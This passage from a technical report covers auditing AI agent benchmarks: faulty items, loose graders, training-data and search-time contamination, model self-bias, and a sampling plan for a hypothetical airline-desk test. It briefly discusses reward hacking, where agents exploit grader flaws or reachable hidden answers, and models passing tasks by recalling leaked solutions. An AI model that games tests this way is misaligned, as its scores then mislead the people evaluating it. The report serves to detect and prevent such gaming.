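| Hidden test information is within the agent's reach | 8 | Test data and answers kept in a separate environment that only the grader uses |
| The best answer is already public | 4 | New or unpublished problems |
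| The generator is predictable | 1 | Hidden or varied settings |

The paper's detailed audit only partly supports its abstract, which describes the 24 tasks as showing both flaws and reward hacking, meaning that agents exploited the flaws. In two of the audit's four worked examples, the agent did the real work and ignored the flaw, and in a third there is no evidence that the agent used the flaw. One flaw in the scoring procedure can even hurt agents' scores, because contradictory settings can force a score of zero.

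Still, a flaw that today's agents ignore needs repairing, since a later agent may find it. *AutoLab* (2026) reports that its tasks had already been checked for such flaws. An agent was told to find shortcuts, and any task it could solve without real improvement was repaired or removed. A search by one agent is evidently no substitute for examining the files, the grader and the agents' runs together, as Shao and colleagues did.

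The airline desk is less exposed, because its agents can use only the airline's tools and can't open files. The makers still have to reset the database after every item and keep the reference solution out of anything the tools return. They should also shuffle the records, because if the program always adds decoys at the end of the database, agents can recognize them by their position.

### When several models agree

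Asking several models and accepting the majority's answer works well for settling doubtful items if the models' mistakes are independent. Then, if three models are each wrong on 10% of items, all three are wrong on only 0.1%.

Unanimous answers are much less reliable when models share mistakes. Suppose 6% of the items contain a phrase that leads all three models to the same wrong answer, and their other mistakes are independent. Each model is still wrong on 10% of items overall, but about 7% of their unanimous answers are now wrong. Adding a fourth model that misreads the same phrase wouldn't help.

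Agreement is therefore weak evidence when the models come from the same developer or learned from similar data, when one of them wrote the item, or when they have all seen the reference solution. It is also weak when the difficulty lies in an ambiguous rule, since the models may all choose the more common reading. Agreement also can't make up for judges that are poor at the task. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,876 τ²-bench runs in which model judges tried to identify the failed ones. The judges scored at most 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

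An item that every agent fails may still be valid, as all 15 such items were in Keren and colleagues' evaluation. It is more informative when several agents from different developers, working without hints, reach the same final state and that state differs from the reference solution's. The reference may still be right, but a person should check that item first.

Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between similar models. If the program that tries all 48 combinations, an agent without hints and a human reviewer all arrive at the $45 flight, they are unlikely to have made the same mistake, unless the policy is unclear.

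### What people should review

Human review finds faults that automatic checks miss. *τ-Emotion-Bench* replayed its reference solutions and also reviewed all 580 items by hand, and 101 (17%) needed correction.

If the airline desk's makers can't review all 120 items, they should choose a sample based on how the items were made. In the intermediate and complex levels, each tool sequence has four stories, which probably share some faults. Reviewing one story per sequence covers 10 intermediate and 10 complex items, and adding 10 basic items brings the sample to 30. Finding no faults in a sample of this size is only moderately reassuring, because if 9 of the 120 items were faulty, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about 7% of the time. If a reviewer finds a fault, the other stories with that sequence also need review.

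Reviewers should first solve the item without seeing the reference solution, because a plausible answer is easy to accept. They should then read transcripts of some agent runs. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) runs several leading agents on each new task and checks the transcripts for unintended shortcuts and for cases where more than one answer is reasonable. It redesigns tasks that have either problem.

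A language model can help choose which failed runs to read. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gave two models the transcript, the policy and the reference answer for failed τ-bench runs. The models were told to blame the item only if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably met the customer's request, and a fault in the item best explained the failure. The judges' poor record at spotting failed runs is a good reason to use their answers to choose which runs to read, not to decide which items are faulty.

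When a reviewer finds two defensible answers, the makers can accept both or rewrite the item so that only one is defensible. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that graders accept any solution that the stated task allows. But if the cause is an unclear rule, the makers should rewrite the rule. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* describes seven airline items that had more than one correct answer because the policy was ambiguous. The τ³-bench release repaired the items one at a time and left the policy unchanged. Two of the items depend on the same policy clause, and their reference solutions are now based on opposite interpretations of it.

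## Finding wrong answers and broken items in a finished set

Some faults survive the checks on single items, and in a finished set they are easy to mistake for difficulty. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 software tasks that the team corrected. The agent has to write code that lists the programs installed on a Mac. Under the task's instruction, if the code can't read a program's name, it should use the name of the program's folder. The folder in the test is named "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepts only "Sample". No agent had passed this task, but once the instruction mentioned dropping the ".app", all five tested systems passed it. The team followed up 27 tasks with repaired instructions of this kind. Before the repairs, every agent setup had failed 18 of those tasks. Afterwards, all the frontier systems solved 15.

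### Two audits of tasks that models failed

OpenAI carried out two large audits in 2026, and their percentages are easy to misread. The first covered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that had each already passed review by three engineers. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI asked whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

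| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a detail that the instruction leaves out | 35.5% | The tests import a function by a name that the agent would have to guess |
| The tests cover work that the instruction doesn't request | 18.8% | The instruction describes one bug, and the tests check the repair of three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

That is about 82 tasks. Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, 82 of 500, or 16.4%, are faulty. If no agent could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model was already at 80.9%. (Some models can pass such tasks because they have seen the expected solution in training.)

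The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. OpenAI picked tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently, and faulty tests cause failures, so broken tasks were more likely to be picked. Suppose 100 of the 500 tasks were broken, and o3 consistently solved 20 of the broken tasks and 342 of the 400 sound ones. The remaining 138 tasks would include 80 broken ones, or 58%, although only 20% of the whole set was broken. The 16.4% is a minimum because the audit left out every task that o3 solved consistently, including any whose tests accept a wrong fix.

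OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes this second audit, which had a different design. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, agents repeatedly ran the tests and inspected the software, and a researcher made the final decision. This review marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. In the other, five engineers looked at each flagged task, and they marked 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the whole set.

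These two figures are shares of all 731 tasks, so the right comparison is with 16.4%, not 59.4%. They may also be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

Many of the broken tasks can be passed. The best model passed 587 tasks, or 80.3% of the set. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. The model may have passed some of these by luckily guessing an unstated requirement, but others probably have tests that miss part of the requested work. The engineers judged incomplete tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the set and the agents judged them to be in only 4.1%, which was the largest difference between the two reviews.

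### Auditing every item with a language model

Reviews by five or six engineers per task are too expensive for most test makers. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit, which uses a language model for the first review. It takes a benchmark's code and data and, if they exist, records of agents' runs. One agent collects the files that belong to each item. A second agent checks them for faults in the instruction, the environment and the grading. For every fault, it has to cite the file that shows it and suggest a repair.

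The auditor rates severity by imagining that five experienced people in the field receive only the instruction, and judging whether most of them would produce something the tests accept. A fault is minor if they could, with some effort, work out what the tests require, and major if no amount of expertise would reveal it. An item that is clear but very hard counts as sound. In a levelled set, an auditor that confused difficulty with ambiguity would empty the top level.

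The auditor reads only the item in static mode, and in trajectory mode it also reads what an agent did and how the tests responded. Wang and colleagues ran it in static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major faults in 25.7% of them and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with major faults was 13.2% in mathematics, 20.6% for agent and tool-use tasks and 42.2% for safety tests. It also varied widely between benchmarks of the same kind. The auditor flagged major faults in 44 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a set of long tool-use tasks, but in none of τ²-bench's 114 telecom items.

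All these figures are a model's opinions, and Wang and colleagues tested them in several ways.

| Test | Exact matches | Including partial matches |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 21 faults fixed by Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers that the auditor also found | 66.7% | 81.0% |
| Share of the auditor's 24 findings that matched those fixes | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Share of 56 major findings from static mode that reviewers confirmed | 73% | 91% |
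| Share of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified, from trajectory mode, that reviewers confirmed | 92% | 96% |

The maintainers' fixes are the best evidence because the maintainers made them without seeing the audit, while the other two tests depend on reviewers who were part of the study. Some findings that don't match a fix are still real faults. Wang and colleagues checked 11 findings on seven tasks that the maintainers hadn't changed, and confirmed 8.

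Static mode misses many faults. It reported major faults in only 21 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, although OpenAI's engineers found them in about 82 of 138. On eight benchmarks where Wang and colleagues tried both modes, only about half of the faults that trajectory mode rated as major got the same rating in static mode. Dan and colleagues' audit of SWE-Bench Pro's files flagged 161 tasks, and their audit of failed runs by four agent setups found 39 more. Some faults become visible only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

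SWE-Bench Pro also shows how much the result depends on the definition of a fault, since four reviews of the same 731 tasks gave very different counts:

| Review | Tasks | Share | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, static mode | 85 | 11.6% | Major faults |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% | Broken tasks among those flagged |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% | Broken tasks among those flagged |
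| Dan and colleagues | 480 | 65.7% | Any task they removed or repaired individually |

The last figure includes 223 tasks where the only individual repair was to the grading files, for example to stop the grader from running thousands of irrelevant tests. A percentage of "broken" items means little unless the auditors define "broken".

### What happens to scores when flagged items are removed

Wang and colleagues recalculated published results without the items that trajectory mode had flagged. Average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The leading agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 84.1% when they excluded items with major faults, and to 90.8% when they also excluded items with minor faults. The top three agents kept their ranks, but some lower-ranked agents moved by up to eight places.

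A higher score doesn't prove that the removed items were broken, because removing any items that agents often fail raises the average, even if the items are sound. The risk of mistaking hard items for broken ones is greater in trajectory mode, where the auditor can see which attempts failed. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the auditor also flagged a fair number of items that the agent had passed. It therefore doesn't flag only failures, but it could still be more likely to flag an item because the agent failed it.

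Repairing items and running the agents again gives better evidence. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and ran 19 agents on both versions. Some agents gained more than 10 points, but none moved more than three places in the ranking. Their auditing workflow, which also uses language models, flagged 20 of the 28 repaired tasks (71.4%) and raised 15 false alarms, so 57.1% of its flags led to a repair. It would probably do worse on a set it had not influenced, because it had helped to choose these repairs.

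### BenchGuard and the value of several auditors

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which puts a task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment into a single request and asks a language model to find contradictions between them. It found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, which the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one, the instruction named a data file recorded at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution used another file, recorded at 100 hertz. Annotators and nine subject experts had reviewed the benchmark without noticing. Tu and colleagues then measured how many of the 12 faults each language model could find, but BenchGuard had discovered those faults itself, so the results are weak evidence of how many it misses.

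The test on BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, is more informative. Experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks, correcting 24 faults. Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model, found 13 of them. Five models together found 20, for less than $15, but they produced 383 findings for people to read, nearly eight per task. Counting only faults found by at least two models reduced the 20 to 15, and requiring at least three reduced it to 11. For a first pass, it therefore makes sense to pool the findings and let people reject the bad ones.

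The expert reviewers weren't always right either. They had accepted a reference solution that dropped two samples, although the instruction didn't mention doing so. All five models flagged the problem.

With the same model on the same 50 tasks, Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 of the 24 faults and BenchGuard found 13. That difference is too small to base a choice on. The choice matters more in trajectory mode, where Auto Benchmark Audit can use full records of runs. Neither has been tested much on conversations with a simulated customer, and Tu and colleagues leave interactive tool use to future work.

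For the 120 airline-desk items, a static audit would cost about $72 at Wang and colleagues' average of $0.60 per task, and BenchGuard with five models would cost about $35. Either would cost much less than paying people to check the findings. That checking is needed because deleting everything the auditor flags would be a mistake. Suppose six of the 40 complex items are broken, and the auditor does as well as it did against Terminal-Bench 2's fixes. It would flag about seven items, four broken and three sound. Deleting all seven would leave two broken items in the set and remove three sound ones, quite possibly among the hardest.

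### When the errors gather in the hardest level

If six of 120 items are broken and no agent can pass them, a perfect agent scores 114, or 95%. If all six are in the complex level, it scores 100% on the basic and intermediate items but 34 of 40, or 85%, on the complex ones. The broken items cause this 15-point drop, but it looks like an effect of complexity.

Less capable agents lose fewer points, because they would have failed some of the six items anyway:

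| Success rate on sound complex items | Measured success rate with six broken items | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 15 |
| 80% | 68% | 12 |
| 40% | 34% | 6 |

The true gap between the last two agents is 40 points, but the measured gap is 34. Broken items in the top level therefore make progress look smaller at the level where the makers most want to see it.

The repair of Terminal-Bench fits this pattern. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, 7 medium and 2 easy. The two weakest agents, which scored below 40% before the repairs, scored slightly lower afterwards. Buchanan and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the difficulty of the repaired tasks, since making a hard task solvable doesn't help an agent that rarely solves hard tasks.

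In SWE-Bench Pro, the tasks that needed edited instructions were also concentrated among the hard ones. Dan and colleagues selected a hard group of 51 tasks, mainly ones that at least two of five model families had failed. They later had to edit the instructions for 39 of them (76%), compared with about a quarter of the whole corrected set. Reviewers may have read the hard tasks more closely, but the size of the difference suggests that choosing tasks models had failed also brought in more tasks with unclear instructions.

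Errors don't always gather at the top, though, and expert authors don't prevent them. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research group. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a review with AI assistance flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after people had reviewed them, Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42%. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the numbers by difficulty:

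| Problems | Before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

The hardest problems had slightly fewer errors, but Epoch AI had to remove 14% of these problems, compared with less than 2% of the others. Test makers should therefore measure the error rate at each level instead of assuming it rises with difficulty.

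### Why passes need auditing too

Like most of these audits, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* starts from failures. It reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found the verdict wrong in 23 (15.3%, 95% interval 10% to 22%). In 16 of these, the grader had rejected a correct result, and in the other 7 the task itself was broken. The paper acknowledges that a sample of failures can't show how often graders accept wrong results.

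Graders can often accept incomplete solutions. *Veritas* (2026) removed one piece from each of the reference repairs for 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a software benchmark. The official grader still gave full marks on 36 of the tasks. An agent that leaves out the same piece on one of those tasks will also pass, and reviewers who read only failed runs will miss the error.

Response patterns can help find suspicious items. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, had experts review the 20 multiple-choice questions that the fewest of 21 models answered correctly, and also questions that every model answered correctly. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses correlations between items. On a sound set that measures one ability, agents that pass an item should also tend to do better on the others, so an item is worth rechecking if the agents that pass it tend to do worse.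 This method requires results from many agents, and it can't flag an item that all of them pass or all of them fail, because correlations can't be calculated without variation in the results. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) notes that its measures are for finding items that are bad in general, not items that are unfair to a particular group of models.

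Only a random sample can estimate how many faults the whole set contains. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of agent failures, drew 20 of its test environments at random and checked them by hand. Six had a wrong expected value or an ambiguous output format, including one with a wrong value. The sample is unbiased but small, so the share of the whole set with these faults could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

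### A sampling plan for the airline desk

The makers can review every failure and a random sample of passes. They first run one capable agent once on all 120 items, as a trial run for the audit, and don't publish its scores. If it passes 36 basic, 27 intermediate and 18 complex items, they review all 39 failures and nine randomly chosen passes at each level, for a total of 66 items. They review every failure because the failures probably contain most of the items that are impossible to pass.

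For every pass, the reviewer checks whether the agent really did what the customer asked and obeyed the policy, and whether the grader would have noticed if it hadn't. For every failure, the reviewer decides whether the agent's result was defensible. The makers then scale up what they find in each group:

estimated faulty items = items in the group × faulty items found / items reviewed

With invented findings, the audit might come out like this:

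| Level | Result | Items | Reviewed | Faulty | Estimated faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Passed | 36 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic | Failed | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | Passed | 27 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Intermediate | Failed | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Complex | Passed | 18 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Complex | Failed | 22 | 22 | 6 | 6 |

The estimate is 13 faulty items, or 11% of the set. Auditing only the failures would have found six faulty items in 39, and applying that rate to the whole set would have given an estimate of 18.

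The faults among the passes also affect the corrected score for the complex level. The agent passed 18 of 40 items, or 45%. Dropping only the six broken items it failed would raise this to 18 of 34, or 53%. But about four of the passes were on items that the agent could pass without doing the job, and dropping those too gives about 14 of 30, or 47%. Although a quarter of the level is faulty, the two kinds of fault nearly cancel out for this agent. They wouldn't cancel out for a perfect agent, which would fail the six broken items but pass the four loosely graded ones even if they were graded strictly.

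Two people should review each item independently, because even serious faults are easy to miss. In *BenchBench* (2026), a study of machine-written benchmarks, two reviewers checked 146 items for fatal flaws. They agreed on 97.3% of the items, but these were mostly items in which neither found a flaw. At least one reviewer reported a flaw in five items, and the figures imply that both did so in only one.

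Repaired items also need to be checked. Dan and colleagues gave each edited instruction to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and kept the edit only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. At the airline desk, a colleague could test a repaired request in the same way.

The sample of passes is the weakest part of the plan. If nine of the 36 basic items that the agent passed were faulty, a random sample of nine would miss all of them about 5% of the time. So when reviewers find an item whose grader accepts a mistake, the makers should turn that mistake into a near miss and run it on every item where it applies. For example, if one grader fails to detect a booking on the partner airline, a program can make that booking in all 40 complex items and list the graders that accept it.

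## Checking for leaked items and for bias towards the generating model

A reviewer who reads a successful run can confirm that the agent completed the task, but can't tell whether it worked out the answer or remembered it. New items can have this problem too, because an item can be familiar to a model even if nobody has published it.

The solution to an item mined from a software project is in the project's public history, which models train on. A language model that writes requests for an airline desk was probably trained on τ-bench's requests and may reword one. If the generator is public, anyone can train an agent on its output. An agent with web access may also find the item, or its source, during the test.

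Some developers write practice tasks for a benchmark. In *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote 30 training tasks for OSWorld V2, a computer-use benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked that they were original. This check can keep copies of benchmark tasks out of the training set, but the agent still gets practice at the same kind of task.

### What models recalled about SWE-bench Verified

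Besides auditing the tests in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI checked whether models had already seen the tasks. For every task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's number, description, reference fix and tests, and had it prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for details. GPT-5 had 15 turns and changed its approach after each reply. A judging model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained, from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much about the task.

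For some tasks, all three models reproduced the reference repair or exact details of the description. Given only a task's number, Gemini 3 Flash quoted both, including the line numbers of the change.

The other two published examples are weaker evidence. GPT-5.2 reproduced a repair after a hint that the software "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", but a programmer could guess much of the repair from that hint. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word, but that comment was in the project's public code before the repair, so the model could have learned it without seeing the benchmark. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks showed strong contamination. The same probe found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model recited a complete repair.

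OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, a Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the instruction doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model may have learned this from Django's release notes rather than from the benchmark, but either way it passed because it knew something the instruction left out.

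Test makers could set such a trap on purpose by publishing a few unscored airline items whose reference solution books a flight that nobody asked for. An agent that books that flight has very probably seen the answer.

They can also run OpenAI's probe on their items before release. Anything the judge counts as recall at that stage probably comes from guesswork or the questioner's hints, so the result serves as a baseline for later probes. But a clean result doesn't prove a model is uncontaminated, because training on an item can help a model solve it even if the model can't recite it.

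### Copies in different words

Developers usually remove test items from training data by searching for matching text. This misses training examples that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model how to solve it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such examples in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the rest. For each test item, a program picked out the training examples closest in meaning, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates.

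They found duplicates in the training data for at least 76% of the CodeForces items, which are competition programming problems, and for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the exercises are common tasks such as flattening a nested list, and because a training example also counted as a duplicate if it posed a more general version of the problem.

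The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples each, with and without reworded copies of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. The copies raised scores by 10 to 11 points on the other half, which the models hadn't trained on in any form, so removing the leaked items from a test set doesn't remove the whole advantage. The size of the effect is uncertain because each copied item appeared four times per 10,000 examples, a rate estimated from MBPP's everyday exercises, while the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Leakage would probably raise scores less on an unusual test set.

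Test items generated by a program can still leak into training data after publication. Olmo 3's training data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of program-generated logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since corrected this.

Leaks can also distort the comparison between levels. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, so contamination may raise scores most at the lowest level. Suppose an agent would pass 24 of the 40 basic airline items without leaks. If it has seen ten of the 40, including four that it would otherwise fail, it passes 28. Its score rises from 60% to 70%, and if its score at the complex level is unaffected, the drop between the two levels looks 10 points larger than it is.

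For the airline desk, the makers should compare every item with those in τ-bench and its successors, since TASTE's sampler starts from existing reference solutions. They should compare the wording, the sequence of tool calls and the rules involved, because a text search can miss a copy with new names and dates, while an agent trained on the original could still reuse its plan. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well benchmarks measure what they claim to, also recommends checking whether the source material is likely to be in training data. Makers can't search the private training data of most leading models, so finding no copy is only moderate evidence that an item hasn't leaked.

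### Private seeds and held-out templates

A generator's random draws start from a number called the seed. *MatheMagic* (2025), a generator of mathematics tests, can rebuild a test from its seed or make a new test from a different one. If the airline template is public, its makers therefore have to keep the seed secret until they retire the items. The seed should also be long and random, because anyone with the code could try a common choice such as 42.

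A secret seed hides the items but not the pattern behind them. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of generated reasoning problems, reports what happened when Qwen2.5-7B trained on items from one seed and took a test from another:

| Test | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondBench | Items from another seed | 36.1% | 57.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | The test items themselves | 83.2% | 99.1% |
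| MATH (competition mathematics) | The test items themselves | 52.4% | 97.8% |

*BeyondBench* claims that a model can improve on new seeds only by learning real algorithms. That may be true of its problems, but a 21-point gain from practice is still larger than many gaps between competing agents. The MuSR result is another reason for caution, since scores on a related set of puzzles mostly stayed flat, although Olmo 3 was close to guessing there. An agent that has practised on the airline generator might similarly get better at Mara Lindt's three linked changes but not at other requests.

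Held-out templates help detect this. The makers could publish eight of the ten tool sequences at each upper level and keep two private, with four stories per sequence. An agent that does much worse on the private sequences has probably practised on the public ones. With so few items, however, only a very large gap is informative. If an agent passes 24 of 32 public complex items but only 3 of 8 private ones, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time if all 40 items were independent. The evidence is weaker than that because the eight private items come from only two sequences. Those two sequences might also be harder, which the makers can check by testing agents that had no chance to practise.

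*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even test sets with restricted access can reach a model indirectly, for example when developers train it on another model's outputs. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published sets and strictly filtering for canary strings, which are unique strings that mark a file as test material. A canary works only if copies of the file keep it and developers filter for it.

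### Agents that look up the answer

An agent that can search the web may find the answer to a test item online, even if the item wasn't in its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six sets of medical questions for such leaks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They distinguish three kinds, from least to most severe: search results that point to a benchmark's files or to exam sites, a page that contains the question or its source, and a page that contains both the question and the answer. They detected the first kind from web addresses, the second from overlapping text and the third with a language model as judge. On one set that people had also labelled, the judge found 83% of the leaked answers and had no false positives.

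Wang and colleagues' main agent, Tongyi Deep Research, opened a page with the answer for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set copied on many websites, and for about 1% to 8% in the other five sets. They estimate that leaks raise scores by up to 4%. That estimate assumes that leaked and unleaked questions are equally difficult, but questions whose answers are widely available online may well be easier.

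The leak rate also depends heavily on the agent. Tongyi opened a page with the answer for about 3% of the questions in MedQA, another of the six sets, while Gemini Deep Research did so for 60 of 100 sampled questions.

Wang and colleagues recommend an isolated environment and a full record of each agent's searches. The airline desk already has such an environment, but if somebody tests an agent with a browser, the makers also need the search records.

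### How much a model gains on its own test

Even if nothing leaks, the model that writes a test may have an advantage on it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measure this in two steps. They first divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, because one test may be easier than another. They then compare the result on two tests:

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test

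Suppose the reference agents average 50% on both human-written airline items and items written by model A. If A passes 60% of the human-written items and 65% of its own, its relative scores are 1.2 and 1.3, so its self-bias is 0.1. Yuan and colleagues found an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding for seven models from about the time of GPT-4o.

They tested three possible causes separately:

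| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answers that the model repeats when it takes the test | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Questions on subjects the model is good at | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording that suits the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong reference solutions matter most because they help the generating model and hurt its competitors. Suppose model A writes 40 complex airline items and gets four of the reference solutions wrong. A and a competitor each solve 24 of the 36 items with correct solutions. On the four faulty items, A repeats its mistake on three, which it passes, and solves the fourth correctly, which it fails. The competitor solves all four correctly and fails them all. A therefore scores 27 and the competitor 24, although the competitor solved 28 items correctly and A only 25. In the airline set, a program calculates the prices and the correct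 flights, which should remove much of this bias.

Some models did relatively worse on most or all of the generated tests than on the human-written one. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination, meaning that these models had probably seen the human-written test and so scored too high on it. They support this with a detection method that predicts a model's score on the human-written test from scores on generated tests and treats any excess over the prediction as contamination. This is nearly the same comparison as the one it is meant to explain, so it can't rule out that the generated tests put these models at a disadvantage.

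Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, use rankings instead of human-written tests. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for translation, translate all the texts and grade the translations. For each model, they take its rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two. Since first place is rank 1, a negative number means the model ranks higher on its own benchmark. The table gives averages for translation into English from four languages, including Kurdish and the less widely used Bemba and Aymara.

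| Model | Writes the texts, independent program grades | Writes the texts and grades |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.55 |

Claude ranked more than half a place higher on its own benchmark than on the other two. When the models both wrote the items and graded the answers, each came first on its own benchmark on average. Using an independent grader removed most of Claude's advantage but little of GPT-4.1's.

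Models don't always rank better on their own benchmarks. On Kurdish texts, Gemini ranked very slightly worse on its own benchmark than on the others (+0.005). When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba, GPT-4.1 and Claude also ranked slightly worse on their own (+0.10 and +0.14). Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how varied a model's writing is, because in languages it knows poorly, each model repeats its own stock phrases and then handles them better than its competitors do. Choosing the 50 most varied of 200 texts reduced the bias from writing the texts. For Claude, this bias went from −0.21 on the least varied texts to +0.05 on the most varied.

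Despite this result, an airline test set in English may still be biased. In a second experiment, which used open-ended chat requests, GPT-4.1's bias was about as large in English (−0.21) as in Bemba (−0.22). Both studies tested written answers rather than agents that use tools, so their figures can't be applied directly to an agent test.

### TASTE's results by model family

The items that Keren and colleagues generated with TASTE do test agents, and one model family did nearly all the work. Gemini 3 Flash judged the tool sequences, wrote the items and served as the verifier agent, and Gemini 3 Pro made the items harder. If writing a test helps a model family, Gemini agents should lose less than others when they move from the existing items to the new ones. Averaging Keren and colleagues' results over the airline, the shop and the telephone company gives the opposite:

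| Agent | Points lost, Gemini 3 Flash as customer | Points lost, GPT-5.2 as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 16 |
| Qwen-32B | 20 | 13 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 4 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | not tested |

Gemini 3 Flash's score dropped the most with either customer, even though the verifier stage kept only items that this same model could solve with hints. Its higher starting score, 83% on the existing items with the Gemini customer, can't fully explain the drop, because Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 57% and lost 29 points while Claude started at 73% and lost 10.

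Gemini 3 Pro may have written traps that exploit the weaknesses of its own model family. Or the Gemini models may have seen the existing items, which are public, and earned inflated scores on them. The results can't separate these explanations, because every new item came from Gemini models. They also can't rule out self-bias in the Gemini agents' favor, since those agents' scores might have dropped even more on equally hard items from another writer.

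The choice of model for the simulated customer further complicates the comparison. With GPT-5.2 as the customer, all three agents did better on the shop and telephone items. On the new airline items, both Gemini agents did better but the GPT-5.2 agent did worse. The airline result could suggest that agents do worse with a customer from their own model family, but it may be specific to those 50 items.

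In the AppWorld version, GPT-5.4 wrote the items, and the hardening targeted Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those two agents lost 34 and 30 points, and two DeepSeek models that weren't targeted lost 24 and 30, so the added difficulty wasn't limited to the targeted agents. Keren and colleagues tested no GPT agent on these items, so the results can't show whether having GPT-5.4 write them helped GPT agents.

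### Several writers and separate checkers

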